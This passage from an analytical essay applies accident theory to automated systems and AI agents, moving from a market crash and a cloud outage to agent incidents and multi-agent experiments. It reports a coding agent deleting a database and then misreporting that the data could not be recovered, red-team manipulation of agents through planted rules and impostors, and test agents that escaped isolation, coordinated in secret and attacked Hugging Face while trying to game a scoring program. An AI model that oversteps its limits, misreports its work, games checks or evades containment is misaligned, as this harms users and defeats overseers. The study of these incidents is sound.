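Real accidents have no control groups, but investigators have traced a few failures of automated systems in great detail. Three questions help to sort these failures: did any part fail its specification, had anyone foreseen the interaction, and was there time to recover? The answers distinguish Leveson's component interaction accidents from Perrow's system accidents and show how tight the coupling was.

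### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered within minutes. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010). The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and shares.

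Markets were already nervous about European government debt when a large investor, to protect its shares against a fall, set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the investor could have sold them as a block, hired a broker or managed the sale personally, but chose a computer program. Every minute, the program offered contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

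At first, high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts being sold. When too few other buyers appeared, they began rapidly trading the same contracts with one another, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). This trading raised the volume without bringing in new buyers, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

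A simplified calculation shows how the instruction could become dangerous. Let B be the number of contracts that other people would have traded each minute anyway, and suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute. The volume in minute t is then

V(t) = B + 0.09 × m × V(t − 1)

Volume settles at about 1.1 times B if m is 1, and at about 1.8 times B if m is 5. If m exceeds about 11, volume grows every minute, and so do the program's sales. These values of m are illustrative, but they show that the same instruction could be harmless or ruinous depending on how other firms traded.

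At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then rose, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program kept selling as they rose, until 2:51. The program followed the same instructions during the fall and the recovery, which is good evidence against blaming it alone, though the headline names one trade as the cause.

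The program met its specification, and rapid reselling was ordinary business for the high-frequency firms. On that reading, the crash was a component interaction accident. Perrow, who counts design among the things that can fail, could answer that an order with no price limit was a faulty design. The exchange had foreseen runaway prices, since it had built the safeguard, but the investor presumably did not expect its sales to raise the trading volume that set their pace. People had only minutes to react. The five-second pause covered only the E-Mini, and a second shortage of buyers was just beginning in individual shares.

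The regulators' account may be incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-Mini market that day, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders. If his orders contributed much, the crash was partly an attack.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer reach its database service, DynamoDB, in the Northern Virginia region, and the resulting problems lasted more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces them to the automation that maintains DNS records, which computers use to find the numerical address for a name.

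One program, the Planner, regularly produced plans that matched names to addresses. Three identical programs, called Enactors, applied the plans. They ran independently in different places so that if one failed, the others could continue.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but unusual delays slowed it down.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every name.
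3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, and it did not repeat it.
4. The second Enactor ran its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. This removed the old plan that the slow Enactor had just put in force.
5. DynamoDB's main name now had no addresses at all, and the inconsistent records stopped every Enactor from applying another plan. Engineers had to repair them by hand.

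Each Enactor followed its own procedure. The clean-up deleted an old plan, as it was supposed to, and the check was correct when the Enactor made it. Only the unexplained delay resembles a broken part. Amazon nonetheless attributes the outage to a "latent defect", while also describing an "unlikely interaction" between two Enactors. Both descriptions are accurate, but the defect existed only in the combination of the two, so an engineer who tested one Enactor by itself would have found nothing wrong.

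In hindsight, engineers can see that a second check just before the overwriting would have prevented the failure, and they come to treat the missing check as the defect. heise online's *AWS Outage* goes further and reads Amazon's analysis as pointing to a single point of failure. That is a fair description of how much depended on DynamoDB, but it doesn't describe the failure well, since the failure required two Enactors and a clean-up.

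The interaction had been foreseen only if we describe it broadly. Programmers have known for decades about this type of error, which they call a race condition because the result depends on which of several processes acts first. The designers had even provided for two Enactors updating the same name at once, but not for a slow Enactor with an outdated check coinciding with a clean-up.

Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the DNS records in a little over two and a half hours. By then a second problem had developed in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A management program has to renew a kind of lease on every physical server before EC2 can start anything new on that server. The program relied on DynamoDB, so leases had been running out during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew so many leases at once that they expired again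 before it could finish, and the retries added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming work, restarted machines selectively, and took another three hours to restore the leases.

The recovery then disrupted AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. New servers started before their network settings arrived, so the load balancers' health checks sometimes marked working equipment as faulty. The load balancers repeatedly removed this equipment from service and returned it. The extra load degraded the health checks themselves and triggered an automatic safeguard that removed more capacity. Engineers ended this part of the outage by switching the safeguard off. AWS's customer support site had a similar weakness. It was designed to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond, but the system returned invalid answers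 instead, and the site locked out legitimate users.

These details support Perrow's warning about safety devices better than some of his own examples do, because the backups and safeguards contributed to the accident. Some parts of the system were loosely coupled. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies. Customers who needed to start a new server had no such slack.

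### One agent and a deleted database

The best-known AI accident with a clear failed part happened in July 2025, when a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a database. Huang (2026) recounts in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that an investor named Lemkin had spent days building a program with the agent and had written key limits in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives and created 4,000 fake user records. When Lemkin asked whether he could recover the data, the agent wrongly told him he could not.

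The accident involved only one agent, which overstepped limits that its user had written down, so it was a component failure accident. The system also had slack, since the data still existed and there was time to recover it, but the false report might have stopped Lemkin from trying.

Huang thinks that blaming the agent misses a harder problem. People authorise a task and the software controls individual operations, but the harm comes from the whole sequence. An approval record could show 47 permitted steps without showing what they led to. Such a failure would be an interaction accident inside a single agent. The argument suits cases where every step was allowed, so it fits Lemkin's case less well, although somebody had also built a system that let the agent delete the records without a hard stop.

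A second case in the essay shows that one agent can have several parts. A researcher at Meta told an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and to take no action until she approved. The agent's memory system lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent stop commands from her phone, but it kept going until she shut the process down herself.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

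*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers tried to provoke failures in six agents that shared a setting with them. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran on virtual machines and had email accounts, persistent memory, access to chat servers and permission to run almost any command on their own machines.

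The study reports eleven main cases and five attempts that did not go as the researchers had expected. The table sorts the main cases by how the trouble began.

| How it began | Cases | Part played by other agents |
|---|---|---|
| A person persuaded, pressed or deceived one agent | Six. Agents gave strangers 124 email records, disclosed bank details, let an email server fill up, accepted an impostor as the owner, agreed to leave a chat server after accusations, and disabled an email account to protect a secret | Little or none |
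| A person manipulated one agent, and the effects spread | Two. One agent obeyed a planted set of rules, and one sent a false accusation to its contacts | One agent passed the planted rules to another without being asked |
| A person set two agents to answer each other | One. The exchange ran for at least nine days | Essential |
| The model's provider interfered | One. Its service cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects | None |
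| Nobody came to harm | One. An agent taught another how to download research papers | Helpful |

A person set off nine of the ten harmful cases, usually by exploiting a single agent's willingness to help whoever was writing to it. Other agents contributed to at most three. In the planted-rules case, an outsider persuaded an agent to rely on a document that the outsider could edit later. After the outsider added new instructions, the agent removed people from the chat server and tried to make other agents shut down. It also shared the document with a second agent. This extended the attacker's reach, but the harm would not have occurred without the attacker.

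Attacks are also weak evidence about accidents because an attacker can deliberately arrange conditions that would rarely coincide by chance. If a harmful outcome needs three independent conditions, each present in one run in a hundred, they would coincide by chance in one run in a million. A successful attack proves that a dangerous combination exists, but we can infer very little from it about how often that combination would arise without an attacker, which is what Perrow's theory is about.

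The study's experiments with loops come closer to an accident. They began with a false alarm, when two agents appeared to be stuck in an endless conversation and an owner hurriedly shut one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a loop by telling two agents to reply to each other with a comment and a question. Each agent did as it was told, and nobody had specified when to stop. The interaction was loosely coupled, since the owner had more than a week to notice it, and the loss was small, at about 60,000 tokens (fragments of words), equivalent to a short book.

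In another attempt, an agent named Flux mistook its own earlier messages in a shared channel for messages from a second copy of itself. It posted its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy's, and sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. Shapira and colleagues attribute the mistake to the combination of several agents and a shared channel. It could equally count as a reading error by Flux, since Flux had written all the messages it misread.

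Links between agents also helped. After a researcher made the same suspicious request to two agents, the one that had refused warned the one that had complied, and the second became more cautious. In another test, two agents received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the allegedly compromised account, and each took the other's agreement as confirmation. They would probably have made the same check if the warning had been true. Because the two agents ran on the same model and relied on the same account, their agreement was little more evidence than one agent's opinion.

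In an opinion article in Mint, India's chief economic adviser cites *Agents of Chaos* as confirmation of Perrow's theory and calls its catastrophes "systemic, not componential". The study partly supports this, because its failures arose from joining a language model to memory, tools and several people at once. But the article doesn't separate attacks from accidents, and its count of eleven breaches includes a case in which two agents helped each other download a paper. It also says that coupling was tight because actions spread instantly, which is hard to reconcile with a conversation that lasted nine days. Shapira and colleagues attribute many of the failures to what individual agents lack, including a reliable record of whom they serve and a sense of when a task is beyond them.

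### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some found an unauthorised way to exchange messages and to get past the limits on their access. About 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research after working inside OpenAI for six days.

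According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They had found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but wrongly assumed that the program would also check how they got them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its version of the program made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

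*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, an essay from Silicon Prairies, takes its title from Perrow and argues that we should expect, and even welcome, such incidents as technology becomes more complicated. Its main evidence is a 1988 incident in which a graduate student released a program to measure the size of the early internet. The program spread so aggressively that it overwhelmed about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the network, and the shock led to the first national team for responding to computer emergencies. The comparison is useful for thinking about institutions, but it does little to show that either event was a normal accident. The essay attributes the 1988 incident to a bug in the student's code, which makes it look more like a component failure that spread quickly.

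The investigations provide better evidence of interaction. METR found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that endangered their own tasks to gain information for the others. OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from one another. One agent stopped after noting that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission, which no one could have predicted by studying either agent alone.

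But many parts also failed individually. The agents went beyond the limits of their tasks, and some recorded in their reasoning that they were doing so. Other agents saw the same messages and refused to take part, so the messages did not make misconduct inevitable. The barriers meant to isolate the agents did not hold. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for public products, or its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, to these tests. The test was also partly faulty. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and this 22 per cent made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. These unsolved tasks were a common cause, because many separate agents were stuck for the same reason.

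IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. In early July, agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff repaired it and closed some of the gaps, but the leaders of that response did not know how significant the messages were, so the tests resumed. Agents had a new message board by 8 July and began the main attack on 11 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

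The chronology resembles the one before Three Mile Island, when a few engineers knew about the danger but the operators did not. It also shows that coupling can change during a single incident. OpenAI had more than six weeks to act after the first sighting, but once the attack was under way, the agents got much further in two days than the staff realized.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also reports that, in a later test, its product software and instructions could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If these claims are right, one ordinary safeguard might have prevented the breach, which supports the view that individual parts failed. However, OpenAI built the test after the incident and judged its monitoring with hindsight, so both claims call for caution. A missing safeguard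 would also explain why nobody stopped the agents but not why they began to cooperate. At Three Mile Island, a single working valve might have prevented the accident, but Perrow still counted it as a system accident.

The incident fits Perrow's definition in that several failures combined to do what none would have done alone, but it is not a component interaction accident, because too many parts breached their specifications. It is also doubtful that the incident was "unanticipated", as the definition requires, because part of the company had already seen a small version of it. The action plan in OpenAI's technical report deals separately with security, monitoring, model training and incident response. Each of these repairs is sensible whether or not the incident meets Perrow's definition. However, OpenAI had designed the tests as thousands of separate runs, and the agents turned them into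 a densely connected system. A review that assesses each run on its own could overlook such connections again.

### Missing failures and uncounted safe runs

All of these cases became public because they were dramatic or embarrassing. AWS publishes Post-Event Summaries only for events with broad and significant effects on customers, so two Enactors that briefly interfered with each other and recovered would not appear there. Shapira and colleagues set out to find vulnerabilities, did not estimate how often failures happen, and omitted some of their unsuccessful attempts.

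Such selection can distort the apparent share of interaction accidents. Suppose that of 1,000 failures, 900 each come from a single faulty part and 100 come from interactions. If companies publish 1 per cent of the first group because they are dull, and 10 per cent of the second because they are strange, readers will see 9 component failures and 10 interaction accidents. Interactions would seem to cause more than half of all failures when they cause a tenth. Selection could also make interaction accidents seem rarer than they are, because a broken part is easier to identify and repair, and investigators may stop looking once they have found one. Investigators may never learn of silent failures.

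More incident reports would help only if someone also counted the runs they came from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, and it wants companies to track such incidents systematically. Without the number of comparable runs that went well, readers cannot tell whether 44 is many or few. The Hugging Face investigation has the same gap because METR analysed only agents that had used the message board at some point. Its findings therefore cannot explain why most of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests never used it.

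## Experiments that keep the agents fixed and change how they interact

Experiments can show what the same agents would do under a different arrangement, which case reports cannot. Researchers can run one model many times and change only who works with whom, in what order or through which channels. If the results differ, the model's training cannot explain the difference. A bad result may still be one agent's mistake rather than an interaction accident. An agent that reads another agent's email has different input from one that reads only the task, and it may make a mistake because of that input.

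### One model, alone and in an organisation

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with groups built from the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models they mainly tested. They wrote 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. In ten of the tasks, which draw on conduct that US federal agencies have penalised, a consultancy has to write a proposal. In the other two, a software team has to write a program.

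In the consultancy, each agent has a role, such as research director, cost analyst or web searcher, and emails the agents on its contact list. A communications director writes the final proposal. The single agent receives the same request with a list of the roles and simulates their discussion before writing its proposal.

In one request, a bank wants to raise its profit on consumer loans by 25 per cent. It mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who refinance and pay late fees. A single agent refused to target these people and proposed clearer loans and financial education instead. An organisation of agents running the same model recommended concentrating on zip codes where households earn less than $45,000, selling loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and preparing documents to defend these practices to regulators.

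Seven language models scored the ethics of the proposals from 1 to 7, using rules adapted from Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored an average of 2.92 points higher than organisations. Single agents refused more often, and refusals earn nearly full marks for ethics, but single agents still led by 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. The organisations did better on the business goals. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also rated the single agents as more ethical, but they rated only 74 proposals, with one rater for each, and none of them was an expert in ethics.

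Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. Dividing the work had narrowed what each agent considered. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those preparing financial projections or searching the web usually just did their part. A single agent saw the whole problem and always reasoned about the ethics. Objections also failed to spread. Agents ignored emails that raised concerns, and later stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. Others added a caveat to an unethical suggestion instead of rejecting it. These explanations are plausible, but they come from transcripts, not from an experiment that removed one cause at a time.

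The treatment of objectors complicates the idea that slack makes systems safer. When an agent refused to take part, slack in the system let the others pass their work along a different route, and the organisation still delivered its proposal.

One software task was to write a program that recommends 50 news articles. The program had to attract as many views as possible and keep misinformation below 5 per cent, but the researchers had given false articles higher expected views. In one run, 20 per cent of the single agent's recommendations were misinformation, compared with 88 per cent of the team's. One agent on the team had written in the documentation that the program would minimise misinformation. Another had written code that put the articles with the highest misinformation scores at the top. This order is described as "priority" in a code comment, which would make sense if the list were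 for somebody to check. The agent may therefore have misunderstood what the ranking was for, although Shen and colleagues do not suggest this.

Some components did fail in these examples. The ranking code and the single agent's program each broke a written requirement, and the director who wrote the loan proposal broke the rules that the researchers used as their standard, so none of these cases is a component interaction accident in Leveson's sense. But the same model mostly kept to the rules when it worked alone, so the arrangement changed how often a component failed. An engineer might describe such an agent as a part that fails under certain operating conditions, in this case its task and the messages it receives.

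Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, studied an organisation of two agents. The first receives a harmful request and may pass work to the second, which runs on the same model and sees only the instruction it is given. The researchers tried 49 harmful requests on six models. Four of the models produced more harmful output with delegation than when working alone, and the other two produced less.

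With some of the models, the first agent seldom passed on an openly harmful instruction. It usually reworded the request to leave out the harmful purpose, so the second agent had less reason to refuse and often produced what the user had wanted. This is closer to a case of working components causing harm together, because the second agent may have received nothing objectionable, although the first agent should have refused.

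Each model complied fully with at least 14 per cent of the requests when working alone, so none was fully safe to begin with. The comparison is also uneven, because Ying and colleagues put the delegating agent under pressure to finish the job, for example with a deadline, but not the single agent. When they later removed the pressure for two models, harm fell a great deal with one but stayed above its single-agent level, and hardly changed with the other. Pressure therefore explains part of the increase for one model, and delegation probably explains some of the rest.

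### Four roles in 24 orders

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) kept the agents and the number of links the same and changed only the order in which the agents spoke. The four agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, which allows 24 possible orders. They assessed 5,760 invented loan applications, which covered every combination of 12 names, five credit scores and a few incomes, ages, visa statuses and loan sizes. Each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision.

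| Model (size in billions of parameters) | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Range in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | about 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72) | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | about 21 |

With the smallest model, the system approved about 2,100 of the applications under one order and about 5,500 under another. These figures come from the paper's appendix, which is the better guide because it charts the approval rates for every order tested. The main text gives narrower ranges, from 67 per cent to above 95 per cent for the smallest model and a 14-point range for the 70-billion-parameter one, and does not explain the difference. All three models date from 2024, and the smallest is far weaker than anything a bank would be likely to use for such decisions today.

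Bajaj and colleagues think the first agent sets a frame that the others follow. The agents approved the fewest applications when the risk manager spoke first, and the most when the data scientist or the consumer advocate did. But changing the order can also change who speaks last, and the last agent makes the decision. This makes it hard to separate the first speaker's influence from the last speaker's authority in the small model, whose agents disagreed fairly often.

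Bajaj and colleagues also report that agents using the larger models agreed with one another more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so that the first agent's decision passed down the chain unchanged. If so, the group's approval rate was the first agent's approval rate, and the first agent had read only the application, as it would have done alone. Four roles with different standards, and a rule that the first agent's decision stands, would then be enough to produce a range of 22 points without any interaction.

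Bajaj and colleagues say instead that the roles' approval rates are much closer together when each role works alone, but they give no figures. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Either way, the later agents contributed almost nothing, so a bank that used such a chain would have only one opinion on each applicant while thinking it had four.

No agent in this experiment clearly broke its instructions. A risk manager is supposed to be stricter than a consumer advocate, and nobody had told the agents whose view should prevail. In that respect, the result is closer to a component interaction accident than the consultancy's proposals are. But calling it an accident would go too far, because the paper mostly reports how many applications the agents approved in each order, not how many of those decisions were wrong. The experiment also reveals little about complexity or coupling, since every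 order had the same links and no second round.

### More links and more messages

Perrow's theory suggests that interaction failures should become more common as the number of links rises. Shen and colleagues tested a similar idea by randomly generating 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents. Some were hierarchies, some had a central hub, and others were flat or random. How densely the agents were connected barely affected the scores for business or ethics. Hierarchies and hubs scored slightly lower on both. The agents' instructions mattered more. The researchers had told some agents to ignore ethics, and organisations with fewer of these agents behaved better.

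The results for software teams using Opus 4.1 support the same conclusion. Single agents scored about 0.95 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas teams of two, four and eight agents all scored between about 0.75 and 0.85. A team of eight contains 28 pairs of agents and a team of two only one, so if every pair carried its own risk of a harmful interaction, the largest teams should have done far worse than the smallest. Most of the drop seems to have come from dividing the work, however many agents shared it. With the newer Opus 4.5, however, ethics scores fell as teams grew.

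These results are evidence against a simple density prediction, but they don't refute it. A contact list determines whom an agent may write to, and the agents stopped writing to objectors, so they used fewer links than they had. The scores also measure the finished proposal, which some messages may have made worse and others improved.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025; expanded in 2026) is a larger study that separates these effects better. It compared a single agent with four kinds of group, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six collections of tasks, including financial research, web browsing, software repair and planning in Minecraft. In total it tested 260 combinations of model, task collection and arrangement. Tools and prompts stayed the same, and every arrangement had the same total budget for reasoning.

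The groups differ in which agents exchange messages. Independent agents work separately, and their answers are combined without being compared. In a centralised group, a coordinator assigns the work and checks it. Decentralised agents debate as equals. A hybrid group has a coordinator, but its workers also send each other some messages directly.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Coordination overhead | Coordination failures | Trace-level error amplification |
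|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 0% | none possible | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 3.2% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 1.8% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 12.4% | 5.1 |

Overhead is the number of extra reasoning turns an arrangement needs. A single agent took about 7 turns per task and a hybrid group about 44. Coordination failures include misread messages, conflicts over who does what, and agents working from different versions of the facts.

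As one would expect from Perrow's theory, coordination failures did not occur among agents that exchanged no messages, and were most common in the hybrid groups, which had the most elaborate connections. But the hybrid groups still completed more tasks than the independent agents, because connections prevent errors as well as cause them. For example, single agents left out information they needed in roughly 16 to 25 per cent of cases, compared with 8.3 per cent for centralised groups.

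The number of links alone is also a poor predictor of coordination failures. Three workers under a coordinator have three links, as do three equals who can all message one another, but the equals had nearly twice the rate of these failures.

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate by Kim and colleagues, based on the text of each run, of how far errors multiplied the work. The share of failed tasks rose only from 53.4 per cent for a single agent to 63.0 per cent for independent agents, or by a factor of about 1.2. Independent agents exchange no messages, so their errors could not have spread from one to another. The errors reached the final answer because nothing compared the agents' answers first. These were ordinary component failures that went unchecked, and they occurred in the group with the fewest connections.

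Kim and colleagues used a regression to see which measurements went with better or worse performance. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658), though it did seem to matter more on tasks that a single agent already did well (p = 0.022). They conclude that efficiency and overhead better explain the differences between arrangements. But the regression was a poor test of this, because it used the same amplification figure for an arrangement on every task. It therefore had only five amplification values, and the other measurements changed whenever the arrangement did. Neither the non-significant result nor the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4 shows how much spreading errors affect whether a group succeeds.

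The harm from overhead is more obvious, since every message uses part of a fixed budget. To make a wall of diorite in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the material and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised group gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed to be a separate task. On these planning tasks, groups succeeded 39 to 70 per cent less often than single agents. In financial research, where one agent could read the news while another studied company filings, centralised groups succeeded 80.8 per cent more often. Averaged over all six collections, groups did almost exactly as well as single agents.

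### Judges, reviewers and warnings

An obvious remedy for the order effects in Bajaj and colleagues' loan decisions is to stop the agents from reading one another's opinions. In a second arrangement, the four agents assessed each application separately, so none spoke first and order could no longer matter. A judge (another agent running on the same model) then read their recommendations and decided.

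The small judge then approved 98.3 per cent of all applications, including 95 per cent of those with low credit scores. In the chains, the same model had approved about 73 per cent of the low-credit applicants on average. Bajaj and colleagues think that the judge leaned towards approval whenever the recommendations conflicted. A common fairness test would have missed the problem, because it compares approval rates across ethnic or other groups, and these are nearly equal when almost everyone gets a loan. The change that caused this silent failure was supposed to make the decisions more stable.

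The failure came more from using a weak judge than from using a judge at all. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the judge approved 81.7 per cent of applicants overall, ranging from 75 per cent of those with low credit scores to 90 per cent of those with high ones. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's full title that safety depends on topology and "not on model scale or alignment". Bajaj and colleagues also don't report the result of simply counting the four votes without a judge, which would show how much of the leniency came from the judge and how much from the voters.

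Reviewers were no more reliable in Shen and colleagues' software teams. Another coding agent had to approve each piece of work, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and accept the result. In one run, an agent designed a fairly balanced news ranking, then approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation, without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suspect that having a reviewer makes the author less careful, since each agent can leave the ethics to the other. If so, the check itself would create a new kind of failure, but they did not compare teams with and without reviewers.

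The paper also lists among its contributions experiments in which simple forms of review failed to close the gap between organisations and single agents. It does not describe these experiments or give any figures for them, and it mentions monitoring agents only as a subject for future work, so the claim is unsupported for now.

Ying and colleagues also tried a warning in place of a reviewer. They told the delegating agent that everything its subordinate did would be logged and traced back to it. With DeepSeek-V3.2, this cut harmful output to below the level of a single agent. With GPT-5, harmful output rose by eight tasks out of 49, though chance may account for part of the increase. Ying and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 made its instructions look more innocent, so the second agent complied more readily. A company could not safely assume that a warning tested on one model would help with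 another. A safety notice to the second agent made little difference with GPT-5 and helped only modestly with DeepSeek.

The prediction that checkers introduce failures of their own has reasonable support, at least from the results with the small judge. Perrow's broader suspicion of added safeguards has less support. In Kim and colleagues' study, groups with a coordinator completed 46.3 per cent of their tasks and independent agents completed 37.0 per cent, so the coordinator prevented more failures than it caused. The coordinator also divided up the work, so checking may explain only part of the difference. A single agent did just as well as the coordinated groups and completed about three times as many tasks for the same amount of text.

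### Whether better models remove the problem

If Perrow's theory carries over to agents, putting better models into an unchanged arrangement should reduce interaction failures more slowly than other failures. Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which makes a direct comparison possible. They fitted the scores to an equation of the form

score = baseline + β₁ × organisation + β₂ × new model + β₃ × (organisation and new model)

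Each of the three terms written in words equals 1 when it applies and 0 when it doesn't. β₁ is the gap between an organisation and a single agent with the older model, and β₂ is the improvement in single agents from the older model to the newer one. With the newer model, the gap is β₁ + β₃, so a β₃ of zero means the upgrade left it unchanged. The table gives ethics results on a scale from 0 to 1. The sepsis task asked for a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

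| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 (β₁) | Improvement in single agents (β₂) | Gap with Opus 4.5 (β₁ + β₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | −0.483 | +0.066 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | +0.213 | −0.142 |

In the consultancy and on the sepsis task, the gap between single agents and organisations nearly vanished while single agents hardly improved, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The news task fits the prediction, because single agents became much better and the gap stayed the same. Single agents already had high ethics scores on the first two tasks and so had less room to improve, which exaggerates how much faster the organisations' failures fell. Even so, a better model can remove most of an interaction problem without anyone redesigning the organisation.

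Averages may also hide the rare failures that matter most to Perrow. On two of the consultancy tasks, one about a car plant in Detroit and the other about swaying opinion in an election, organisations running on Opus 4.5 still occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores. Shen and colleagues ran each consultancy task about 15 times, which is too few to measure how often such rare proposals occur.

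Two OpenAI models also showed no general gap, but for less encouraging reasons. GPT-4.1 scored low for ethics even when it worked alone, so its score had little room to fall in an organisation. GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails or format them correctly. This kind of gap apparently occurs only with a model that behaves well by itself and can also cooperate.

The loan experiment gives mixed evidence on this point. Bajaj and colleagues maintain that order effects grow stronger with model size, but in their own figures the range shrank from 59 points to about 22, so the larger models' decisions were steadier. Agreement also rose with model size, and later agents caught fewer earlier mistakes. Agents running on the small model agreed about 90 per cent of the time and corrected about 20 per cent of errors, while those running on the larger models corrected almost none.

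Kim and colleagues found that groups help less as single agents improve, and tend to do harm once a single agent completes more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but one part of the evidence is weaker. The regression term that links the benefit of extra agents to single-agent performance is only a tendency once the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same set of tasks. The finding could mean that coordination overhead does not fall as fast as individual errors. However, the study measured completed tasks, and a group can lose its advantage without having more interaction failures.

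### Coupling without a direct test

These experiments changed the number of agents, their order, their roles or their channels. They either kept slack the same or changed it by accident, so none of them tested whether tight coupling turns small faults into large losses.

The nearest thing to evidence is the contrast between planning and financial research in Kim and colleagues' study. They rated the two sets of tasks as almost equally complex, at 0.42 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet groups did much worse than single agents at planning and much better at financial research. Planning in Minecraft has steps in a fixed order, which Perrow counts as a sign of tight coupling, whereas the parts of a financial question can be answered in any order. But Kim and colleagues' explanation is that messages used up the budget for reasoning. That would slow a group down even if no agent made a mistake,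 so it is a different mechanism from a small fault that grows because nobody has time to stop it.

The losses in the other studies went no further than a written proposal, a program on a test set or a decision about an invented applicant. A manager at a real consultancy could still have rejected the loan proposal. Experiments that inject faults into agents' messages and vary the opportunities to correct them are better suited to the question.

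## Failure records: how often interaction is to blame

Experiments can show that an arrangement of agents causes failures, but not what share of ordinary failures comes from interaction. To estimate that share, researchers collect traces (logs of what each agent read, wrote and did) and label what went wrong in each one.

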